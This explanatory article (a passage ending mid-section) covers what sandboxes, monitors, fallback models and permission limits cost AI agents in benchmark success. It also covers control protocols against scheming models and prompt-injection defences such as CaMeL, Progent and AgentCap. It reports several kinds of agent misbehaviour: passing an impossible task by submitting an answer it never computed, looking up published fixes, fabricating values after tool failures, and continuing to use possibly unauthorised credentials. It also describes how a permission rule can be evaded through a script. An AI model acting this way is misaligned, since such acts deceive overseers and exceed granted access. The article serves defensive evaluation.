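# What monitoring, fallback models, sandboxes and permission limits cost AI agents in task success, and whether this bears on restricted goals

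## How the cost of a restriction is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. Companies that deploy agents often restrict them by confining them to part of a file system, shortening their list of tools, having a second system check their actions, or sending some of their requests to a weaker model. Each of these restrictions can prevent harm but can also keep the agent from finishing legitimate work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured this second effect.

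### Agents, harnesses and tasks

A language model by itself only produces text. Other software, called the agent's harness, gives it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Programmers use harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for everyday work. A test of an agent measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the harness can make a large difference. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of coding tasks with no restriction in place. It passed 71.9% of its attempts inside Codex and 34.5% inside Grok Build, a harness from xAI. A study that changed the harness and the restriction at the same time would show very little about the effect of the restriction.

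The tasks come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with automatic checks. One of the best known is Terminal-Bench, for agents that work at a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and a typical one is building a Linux kernel from source. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (a self-contained system with the files the task needs), a set of tests, and a reference solution showing one valid approach.

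The tests check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The task success rate is the share of test tasks whose end state passes the check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that Terminal-Bench scores are generally averages over several runs of the full task set.

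A test result doesn't always show whether an agent did the job. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Some Terminal-Bench tests looked for a script at a path that the instruction never mentioned. This kind of flaw is especially troublesome when measuring the effect of restrictions, because a restricted agent may have to put its work somewhere unusual, and an overly strict test then records a failure that the restriction did not really cause.

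### The same agent, with and without

The usefulness cost of a restriction is the fall in task success, or the rise in spending, when someone adds the restriction and keeps all else the same. The experiment is simple in outline: run one model in one harness on one set of tasks, then run it again with the restriction switched on. Davidovich and colleagues compute two numbers from the pair of runs:

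change in success = success rate with restriction − success rate without

change in spending = 100 × (cost with restriction − cost without) / cost without

The first is measured in percentage points and the second as a percentage of the agent's own starting cost. The second is scaled this way because agents differ so widely in price that comparing dollar amounts would mostly show which model was expensive to begin with.

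Percentage points and percent are easy to mix up. In a hypothetical example, three agents attempt the same 100 tasks, first without restrictions and then in a sandbox.

| Agent | Passes without sandbox | Passes with sandbox | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% |

Agents A and B lose the same number of percentage points, but A loses a quarter of what it could do and B loses half. Agents A and C have the same relative loss, but A leaves twice as many additional tasks undone. A manager with 100 jobs to finish needs the loss in points. Someone asking how badly the sandbox damages a given agent probably wants the relative loss. "A 20% loss" could mean either measure, so readers have to check which one a report uses.

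A restriction can raise the cost per finished task by more than it raises total spending. Suppose it raises agent A's bill for the 100 tasks by 30%, from $100 to $130, and A finishes 60 tasks instead of 80. The cost per finished task then rises by 73%, from $1.25 to about $2.17.

Chance also affects the results, because a language model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Evaluators therefore run several attempts, or trials, per task. Suppose agent A always passes 60 of 100 tasks and passes each of the other 40 about half the time. Its average score is 80, but two runs under identical conditions will often differ by four or five points. One run with a restriction and one without therefore cannot establish that the restriction lowers the score by three points. Running three trials per task, as Davidovich and colleagues did, reduces this variation but does not eliminate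 it.

Average success rates also hide a loss of reliability that matters to customers who need an agent to work every time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that passes a task 75% of the time passes it three times in a row about 42% of the time. If a restriction lowers the average by ten points, to 65%, the chance of three passes in a row falls by fifteen points, to about 27%.

Keeping all else the same is difficult because even the time limit can change how a restriction affects the results. An agent that has to find a way around a blocked download needs longer. Under a short limit, it runs out of time and the benchmark records a failure. Under a generous limit, it finishes but runs up a larger bill. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench ran tasks with ample time, processing power and memory to choose limits that would not affect scores, and version 4.0 of the benchmark gives every task eight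 hours. They also consider any change to the agent's environment a reason to rerun all trials. Davidovich and colleagues used version 2.1, so their figures can be compared with one another but should not be compared with scores from 4.0.

### Safety, usefulness and the frontier between them

A restriction is meant to make an AI agent safer, at some loss of usefulness. The appendix to *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to deploy AI models that may be untrustworthy, offers three ways to define safety and usefulness.

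One way to define safety and usefulness is by who causes a catastrophe. Safety is the probability that the developer's own AI does not directly cause one through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people do not cause one. Under this definition, a developer that holds back its model may make it more likely that other people cause a catastrophe.

Another defines usefulness as how fast the developer moves towards its goals, compared with how fast it would move if it ignored the risk from its own AI altogether. A safety measure might then reduce usefulness by the same amount as slowing all the developer's computing power and labour by 20%.

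In its own experiments, Redwood Research has defined safety and usefulness by whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while working against its operators. Safety is the expected value of deploying the model given that it is scheming, and usefulness is the expected value given that it is not. As a further approximation, the post replaces the safety measure with the probability of catastrophe if the model is scheming, assuming that this risk outweighs all other effects of such a deployment.

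Benchmark results fit this last definition of usefulness best, because they show how much a restriction lowers task success when the agent is simply trying to do the work. They fit only loosely, since a benchmark counts every failed task as an equal loss, unlike real employers. Success rates on ordinary tasks also can't show how much harm a restriction would prevent. Davidovich and colleagues say explicitly that they measured how much their security policies reduced performance, not how well the policies worked as security.

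With both quantities in hand one can compare setups. Imagine that one setup completes 75 tasks out of 100 and stops 60% of harmful actions, while another completes 70 and stops 50%. Nobody should want the second. Strike out every setup that has a rival at least as good on both counts and better on one, and the survivors form the Pareto frontier, the set of best available tradeoffs. Anyone already on the frontier can gain safety only by giving up usefulness. Redwood Research distinguishes two ways to end up safer: better techniques, which push the frontier outward so that the same sacrifice buys more, and a larger "safety budget", meaning that the developer agrees to sacrifice more. (Davidovich and colleagues also draw a Pareto frontier, but theirs plots success against dollars and has no safety axis.)

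According to Redwood Research, developers sometimes do choose points on this frontier. The clearest case is a developer that cares about the right risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is a year behind. Such a developer will look for the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. A developer that cares much less may do the same if safety-minded employees can bargain with it, say by threatening to quit. The developer agrees to give up a certain amount of usefulness, and the employees choose the changes that improve safety most within that limit.

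The model no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to quiet its critics will adopt whatever quiets them at the least expense. Outside risk assessors have to favour what they can justify to their audience, and legislators have to specify verifiable measures in advance. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover at some percentage would restore the efficient tradeoff, but Redwood Research thinks such a law implausible, because it expects companies to run risks on the order of 10 or 20% a year, and regulators who believed that figure would demand something far more drastic than a cap. A low usefulness cost makes a restriction easier to adopt, but other factors may decide whether it is adopted.

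### Four restrictions

Monitoring means that a second system watches the agent and can step in. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists what a monitor can look at: a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning, or internal activity. In Codex, for example, a reviewer agent with a narrower job reads a compact transcript and decides whether an action that crosses a set boundary should run, as described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Monitoring costs money to operate, and it lowers task success through false denials, in which the monitor blocks a harmless, permitted action.

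Fallback sends a request to a less capable model when a classifier flags it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on certain sensitive topics. The company expected the safeguards to catch some harmless requests and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later introduced a new classifier and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Work continues after a fallback, so the loss in task success depends on how often the classifier flags a request and how much worse the weaker model is at those steps. If users turn off automatic switching, Anthropic says, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

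A sandbox is an execution environment in which the operating system restricts file access, network access and privileges. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts; OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the example of package managers and test runners launched by Codex. An agent typically encounters a sandbox through an error message, such as a denied write to a folder or a failed connection. The loss in task success comes from tasks whose obvious solution needs the blocked folder or connection.

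Permission limits are rules that let an agent use only certain tools, or only certain arguments to them. Claude Code users can choose which actions run freely, which need a person's approval and which are always blocked. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, shows how an agent can get around such rules. A rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf`, which deletes files, does not stop the agent from running a script that deletes the same files, because the rule checks only the tool call and does not control the process it starts. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network access to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

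An approval rule and a sandbox do different jobs, though products tend to offer them together. As UT Austin describes the difference, a sandbox determines what the agent can touch, and an approval rule determines when it must stop and ask. The sandbox's limits hold even if the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. In Codex the two are separate settings, so the agent can work without interruption inside the sandbox and ask when it needs to go beyond it. A sandbox rules out some ways of solving a task, while an approval rule leaves them available but takes up somebody's time and attention. An automated benchmark has no person to answer requests for approval, so the experimenter must decide beforehand how they will be answered. If every request is refused, the approval rule restricts the agent much as a sandbox would.

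Developers can build these safeguards into a control protocol, a deployment procedure meant to stay safe even if the main model is working against its operators. Laboratory studies of control protocols, including *Ctrl-Z*, score usefulness on a scale from that of the weaker trusted model alone to that of the stronger model alone.

### Imposed and held restrictions

All four are imposed restrictions, meaning that the environment or another system enforces them whatever the agent wants. OpenAI recommends the sandbox because it lets the user rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell their agents about the limits, so the agents found out when something failed.

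A held restriction is one that the agent keeps because its own goals or dispositions include it. For example, an agent might never open the payroll files because the operating system returns an error whenever it tries, or because it has no inclination to try. The files stay closed in both cases, but the work may go quite differently. An agent that is blocked can spend an hour on a plan that needs the payroll data, hit the error, and start over. An agent with no inclination to open the files would leave the data out of its plan from the beginning, but might still do worse than one that was willing to look. A written instruction to leave the files alone falls somewhere between the two, because nothing enforces it and it works only if the agent is disposed to follow it.

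Experiments with sandboxes and monitors measure how much task success an agent loses when limits are placed around it. Can these measurements help us estimate what an agent would lose if the limits were part of its own goals? The answer matters for arguments about the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.

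## Coding agents in a locked-down operating system

In Terminal-Bench, an agent normally works as root, the administrator account on a Linux system, and can install software, change system files and download from any website. A company's security rules usually restrict some of these actions for both people and software. Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench, which adds such rules to an existing benchmark, to measure how such restrictions affect task success. They ran twelve pairs of a model and a harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 trials.

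### How the operating system enforces the limits

The open policy runs the agent as root, with a writable file system and unrestricted internet access. The non-root policy makes the agent an ordinary user but leaves the network and file system open. The strictest policy, "NIST-derived high", restricts privileges further and limits the network and file system. Davidovich and colleagues drew on a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, but don't claim that their policy complies with it.

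Under the strictest policy, all outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to 205 approved domains and rejects the rest with the web error 403. The list, adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code, includes GitHub, the Python package index PyPI and Ubuntu's download servers. The experimenters added no domains to suit the tasks, so the list omits 21 of the 30 domains that the benchmark's own solutions rely on.

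System directories such as `/usr` and `/etc` become read-only, but the agent can write to its workspace, temporary folders and a few caches. It can also read files everywhere, so the policy doesn't protect confidentiality. The agent can't use `sudo`, the command that lets a Linux user act as administrator, and a kernel setting stops any program it launches from gaining extra privileges.

Before each run, automated probes checked that the sandbox blocked forbidden operations, including some bypass attempts, and still allowed permitted ones. If either check failed, the experimenters replaced the sandbox, so the fault was not counted as an agent's result.

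The agents were not warned of these limits, so one that tried to install a package in the usual way received an ordinary system error and had to work out what it meant. Commercial products use similar restrictions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex on Linux can block network access and make the file system read-only except for chosen folders.

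### Success fell and spending rose for every pair

All twelve pairs finished fewer tasks and spent more money under the strictest policy than under the open one. The success rates below cover all 89 tasks, and the last two columns compare the strictest policy with the open one.

| Model and harness | Open | Non-root | Strictest | Loss in points | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | +167.3% |
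| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 9.7 | +29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 11.2 | +18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | +33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 12.3 | +34.8% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 15.4 | +35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 15.7 | +23.0% |
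| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 16.5 | +34.4% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | +46.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 17.6 | +30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 18.3 | +21.4% |

The Claude Fable 5 row describes a mixture of models, because Anthropic's fallback sent 29.9% of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

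Grok 4.5 kept more of its success than any other model, but its total cost for the 89 tasks rose from $46.20 to $123.49, and its cost per finished task nearly tripled, from about 63 cents to $1.85. It still cost less than Claude Sonnet 5, which cost $138.21 and finished far fewer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like the better value of the two leading models because its success rate under the strictest policy was within a percentage point of Grok 4.5's, and it cost only $58.88.

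Most of the drop in success came from removing root access. Averaged over the twelve pairs, success fell by 12.3 points between the open policy and the non-root policy, and by only 2 more under the strictest policy. This makes sense because an ordinary Linux user already can't write to most system directories or install packages for the whole machine, so making those directories read-only adds little. The move to the strictest policy changed the network, file system and privileges together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the last 2 points.

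Four pairs, including Grok 4.5, scored slightly higher under the strictest policy than under the non-root one, probably by chance. Each task had three trials, and a pair's success rate varied between repetitions by a standard deviation of up to five points. Davidovich and colleagues therefore present the losses as a spread and decline to rank the models. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5's 18.3 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's 18.0 is too small to be meaningful, but the eleven-point difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

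The unrestricted scores are close to those others have obtained. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an archived leaderboard, lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 74.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 78.4%, each within about a point of the figures above, though Claude Fable 5 is almost five points higher there. The leaderboard's top entry, GPT-6 Astra at 87.4%, dates from September 2026 and was not among the twelve models tested. All four members of the Boundary-Bench team work at Accomplish AI, which also paid for the runs. But they have released the tool, so anyone with the budget can repeat the runs.

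### Swapping the harnesses

Only Grok 4.5 ran in Grok Build, so its small loss could have come from either the model or the harness. Davidovich and colleagues therefore also ran Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in each other's harnesses.

| Model and harness | Open | Strictest | Loss in points | Relative loss | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 9% | +167% |
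| Grok 4.5, Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | 13.9 | 18% | +98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 25% | +16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | 9.0 | 26% | −20% |

Moving Grok 4.5 into Codex doubled its loss in task success, so a good part of its apparent robustness to the restrictions depended on the harness. Moving GPT-5.6 Luna into Grok Build halved its loss in percentage points, but only because its success rate was much lower there to begin with. Luna lost about a quarter of its successes in both harnesses. It also spent less in Grok Build under the strictest policy, but its success rate of 25.5% was too low to make the saving worthwhile.

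The harness swap covers only two of the twelve models, and changing the harness also changes the prompt and the tools. It still shows that a loss measured for a model in one harness doesn't carry over to the same model in another.

### Which tasks were still possible

An agent could fail a task under a strict policy because it adapted badly or because the policy made the task impossible. To separate these cases, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's reference solution to every task under the strictest policy. Fifty solutions still passed. For the other 39 tasks, they tried to write new solutions using only permitted operations. They succeeded for 32 and found no permitted solution for the remaining seven.

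Six of the seven explicitly require a change to a protected part of the system. In one, the agent must install a program in `/usr/local/bin`, which the policy has made read-only. The seventh requires counting the tokens in a dataset hosted on Hugging Face, which isn't on the list of approved sites, and no approved site has a copy. Yet 13 trials passed this impossible task by submitting the expected number, 79586, because the benchmark's test checked only whether that number appeared in a file. In one of these trials, the download had failed and the agent had counted nothing. It may have memorised the answer in training, but this can't be confirmed from the logs.

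Some of the 32 new solutions are trivial. Several skip an installation that the task didn't need, and one sets the agent's home folder to a location it can write to. Others are inventive. The reference solution for a task about setting up a web server for code installs system packages, creates a user account and runs a login service as root. The replacement builds a login service in Python that accepts the expected user even though no such account exists on the machine. Another replacement gets its C compiler from a Python package. These solutions show that the tasks are possible, but not that an agent should be expected to find the same route within the time limit.

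*PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with large collections of tools, does not need such an audit. It blocks useful tools without telling the agent, but chooses them so that at least one workable path remains. Boundary-Bench applied a fixed policy to tasks that other people had written, so it could only check afterwards which tasks could still be completed.

The audit also found five tests that checked for details the task had never required, such as a program being installed in one particular place. Davidovich and colleagues broadened these tests to accept work in the agent's own workspace and applied them under all three policies. In a task about building the database program SQLite, success under the strictest policy rose from zero to 80.6%, because the agents had built it correctly in a place the old test didn't check. Success on a second task rose from zero to 19.4%, and the other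 three results didn't change. In one of those three, agents installed a statistical package and almost always computed the right answers, but every trial failed because they left the package where a second program couldn't find it.

Under the strictest policy, the agents' success rate fell by an average of 14.3 points across all 89 tasks. Leaving out the seven impossible tasks reduces the loss to 8.6 points, and also using the repaired tests reduces it to 7.4, a fall from 72.5% to 65.1%. So roughly half of the 14.3-point loss does not reflect how well the agents handled the restrictions. Agents still differed widely. On the 82 possible tasks, with the original tests, Grok 4.5 lost 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 13.5.

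The seven impossible tasks affected Grok 4.5's bill even more. Subtracting its costs on the 82 possible tasks from its total gives about $1.28 for the other seven under the open policy and about $47.85 under the strictest. That difference is 60% of its total increase in spending. On the possible tasks alone, its costs rose by 68%, compared with 167% across all 89 tasks, though this was still the largest increase of any pair. GPT-5.6 Sol's spending on the seven impossible tasks rose only from $3.94 to $7.21.

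Nearly all of the remaining loss fell on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on those dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked dropped from 73.8% to 71.8%. The two groups had been about equally hard before the restrictions. Before paying for any agent runs, a company with known solutions to a sample of its own tasks could replay those solutions under a proposed policy to get a fair idea of where agents will struggle.

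### How the runs failed

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failures on the 82 possible tasks by when the run ended. A failed run counts as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time limit, as an early stop if it was among the fastest tenth of runs for its task, and as a wrong solution otherwise.

| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
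| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The restrictions hardly ever made agents quit sooner. When the same pair passed the same task, it also took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, under the strictest policy.

These labels are based on elapsed time, so they don't distinguish an agent that worked for half an hour and then openly admitted defeat from one that handed over a broken program and called it finished. Both would count as wrong solutions, though an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

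The share of timeouts also depends on the benchmark's time limit. Most of the additional timeouts came from the four models running in Terminus-2, a harness made for Terminal-Bench, while the OpenAI models in Codex added almost none. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its score on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that a longer time limit closed the gap. The release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) lists eight tasks from the previous version in which at least one valid approach could not reliably finish with the resources provided. Terminal-Bench reports that frontier models rarely or never run out of time under the eight-hour limit of version 4.0, so some of the timeouts under the strictest policy would probably have become passes there.

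To see where the extra money goes, Davidovich and colleagues picked two tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on each 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strictest. Success stayed at about 84% on the first task, which involves building CompCert, a compiler for the C language. Success fell from 90% to 29% on the second, which involves building Caffe, an old machine-learning library, and obtaining a standard collection of images for it. Yet the median cost per run rose by nearly the same factor in both, 2.9 for CompCert and 3.0 for Caffe.

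The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the increase to the agent building workarounds. When its usual method failed, the agent compiled a set of tools from source code or found substitute data, which took many more steps. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones because the agent had usually gone through the whole workaround before failing.

Costs tripled on these two tasks but rose only 16% for Luna overall, partly because both tasks are among the 32 that needed a new solution, where the increases are concentrated. Across all twelve pairs, the average cost of such a task rose to 2.59 times its original level, compared with 1.14 times for the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked. These averages also weight all tasks equally, whereas a customer's total bill depends mostly on the expensive ones.

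### What agents do when an action fails

The strictest policy denied no actions in two thirds of the 2,051 trials with complete logs. It denied at least one action in 14.4% of trials on the 50 tasks with working reference solutions, compared with 51.6% of trials on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution.

Agents that hit a limit often retried blocked network requests, but they never repeated a denied write or a denied privileged operation. This may be because a failed web request could work a minute later, while a read-only error looks final. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, and about 62% of all network denials were repeated attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same trial. One destination was retried 86 times. Some of the repeats came from package installers, which retry by default.

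On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, trials passed 66.2% of the time when no action was denied and 46.7% when at least one was. Denials may not have caused this difference, because harder tasks may produce both more denials and more failures. The logs also show no denial when an agent foresees a limit and plans around it. They are least complete for Grok 4.5, where they would be most interesting, with complete logs for only 213 of its 801 trials.

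*LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of guardrails that check an agent's tool calls, tested whether agents do better when a denial names the missing requirement. With this explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 across five models, and agents met the requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases instead of 5.5%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance, and one of the five models did worse. Explanations might help even less under the policies of Boundary-Bench, where an agent can't unlock the root account by first looking up a customer or asking for confirmation.

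A blocked agent may also conceal that it was blocked. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly signalled a failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported it honestly. The operating system in Boundary-Bench returns explicit errors, so agents there should fabricate less than agents whose tools fail silently. The outcome table doesn't record what the agents told the user, so it can't be used to check this.

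An agent's persistence can cause worse harm than wasted money. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which adds impossible and ambiguous tasks to Terminal-Bench 2.1, warns that an agent may recognise a limit and carry on regardless. It cites OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns. Grok 4.5's attempts at seven impossible tasks cost $48, but they took place in a sealed sandbox, where the expense was the only harm.

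### Tests on other tasks

Restricting a coding agent's network access can lower its benchmark score without making it less useful, because many coding benchmarks take real bugs from public projects and the fixes are already online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro, after removing each project's later history and limiting the network to package registries. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. An audit of Opus 4.8's unrestricted runs had found that the agent looked up the fix in 63% of its successes.

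Other benchmarks have had the same problem. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code when the network was open, and all four scored higher than they did when it was closed. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, closed the network after 31% of runs in an earlier version retrieved the change they were supposed to write.

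Lookups of this kind can't explain much of the loss in Boundary-Bench, because most of it already appears under the non-root policy, which leaves the network fully open. Even the strictest policy allows access to GitHub, where an agent could find a lot of published code.

The closest comparable experiment, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also measures the security gained, which Boundary-Bench does not. It ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses on 23 coding tasks, switching one security setting on and off at a time. The tasks contained planted malicious material. The experiment measured the share of checks on the legitimate work that passed and the attack success rate, defined as the share of checks for the attacker's intended effects that came out positive.

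| Setting | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Change in work checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 points |
| Path restriction | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 points |

Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks but sharply reduced task success. Of the 162 additional checks that failed, 161 required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to download a package, and installing it also triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. Blocking the download stopped both the attack and the task. Read-only mode was a worse trade-off. It blocked edits that the tasks required and prevented few attacks, because few had succeeded without it.

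These losses aren't directly comparable with those in Boundary-Bench. Zhu and colleagues count individual checks, so an agent can fail a task and still get most of the credit. They also tested each setting on only two to four tasks, chosen with that setting in mind, and a different pair of tasks could have shown only a small loss from network isolation. The attacks were present whether a setting was on or off, so a restriction could raise the work score by stopping an attack from spoiling the work.

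Path restriction, which confines an agent's file access to permitted folders, is the closest of the three to the file-system limits in Boundary-Bench. It did not reduce overall task success, because agents could do the legitimate work inside those folders. In the Codex harness, it cut the success rate of the tested attacks from 100% to zero, but in Claude Code the rate stayed at 97.5%.

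## Agents whose tool permissions are limited to the task

Boundary-Bench applied the same policy to every task. An agent that handles someone's email and bank account may need limits that change with each request, because it needs a payment tool to pay a bill, but having that tool while summarising an inbox is dangerous. Most designers of such limits focus on a single threat, prompt injection.

### Prompt injection

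A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. When an agent opens an email, the message joins the user's request in the model's input, and the model may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a product review, can therefore try to direct the agent. The user may not notice, because the agent can follow the planted instruction and still finish the original task.

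Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, gave agents working tools for email, files and cloud services, with no added defences. Carefully written injections succeeded in 84.80% of cases on average across four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They succeeded less often against agents that wrote out a plan before starting (79.05%) than against agents that chose each step as they went (90.55%), even though nothing forced the planning agents to keep to their plans.

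One defense against orders planted in incoming text is to search for them and remove them, which works only as well as the search does. Another is to limit what the agent can do, so that an undetected attack can do less harm. A designer can limit the agent's tool permissions and also where data may flow, for example by preventing an account number in a stranger's email from being used as the recipient of a payment. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that these designs need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. That specification usually has to come from the user's request, and many requests don't contain enough information to write one.

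### Paying a bill under three designs

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the electricity bill in my email." The agent has to find the bill, read the amount and account number, and send the money. The inbox also contains a planted instruction to pay a different account or forward the user's mail to a stranger. The difficulty is that the genuine account number and the planted one both arrive by email.

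**CaMeL**, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. A planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a short program, for example to find the newest email from the power company, extract the amount and account number, and send the money. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. A second model extracts the two values from the email, but it has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it take any other action. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against hand-written policies before each tool call.

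The order to forward the user's mail fails because the program has no line that sends email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, explains that outside data can determine which planned branch the program takes but can't add a branch. Outside data can also supply a bad value. If the second model extracts the attacker's account number, the program will pass it to the payment step, where only a policy can stop the payment. A policy that accepts only recipients the user has paid before would stop it, but would also block the first payment to a new supplier.

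Fixed policies can also be too loose. In an example from *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL's rule for a payment tool could still let planted text increase the amount the agent pays. Some checks also have to wait until the program is running, because they depend on facts such as who is allowed to see a particular document. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL can therefore reject a step halfway through a plan that has already passed inspection.

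**Progent** (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of rules about tools and their arguments instead of a fixed plan, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For the electricity bill, they might allow only a search for emails from the power company. After a tool call, the model decides whether the rules may need changing, without seeing what the tool returned. It reads the result and proposes new rules only if it decides that they may.

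A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two sets of rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. So if the first rules already allow a payment to anyone, restricting it to the account on the bill is a narrowing. If they allow no payments, adding one is an expansion. A planted order can fool the model into proposing a payment to the attacker, but the solver will flag it as an expansion too. Whoever approves it must then tell the power company's account number from the attacker's.

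**AgentCap**, described in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), ties an agent's permissions to individual tool calls. The agent has no standing permission to send money, so it must request a token (a signed digital permit) and declare a purpose, such as paying a bill. In the paper's example policy for a bank account, the agent must first have obtained permission to check the balance. The payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the bank.

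The agent could give a false purpose, so AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. It rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content. It allows the electricity bill payment if the user typed the account number, or if the number is in a field that the policy's author marked as trusted, such as a list of saved payees. If the number appears only in the body of the email, AgentCap blocks the genuine payment as well as the fraudulent one.

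A mistaken refusal can have lasting effects under this design because AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal cuts it by 30%. The example payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so one refusal, which lowers the starting score to 0.56, stops the agent from sending money. Each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap between the score and a perfect one, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again.

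### The cost on AgentDojo

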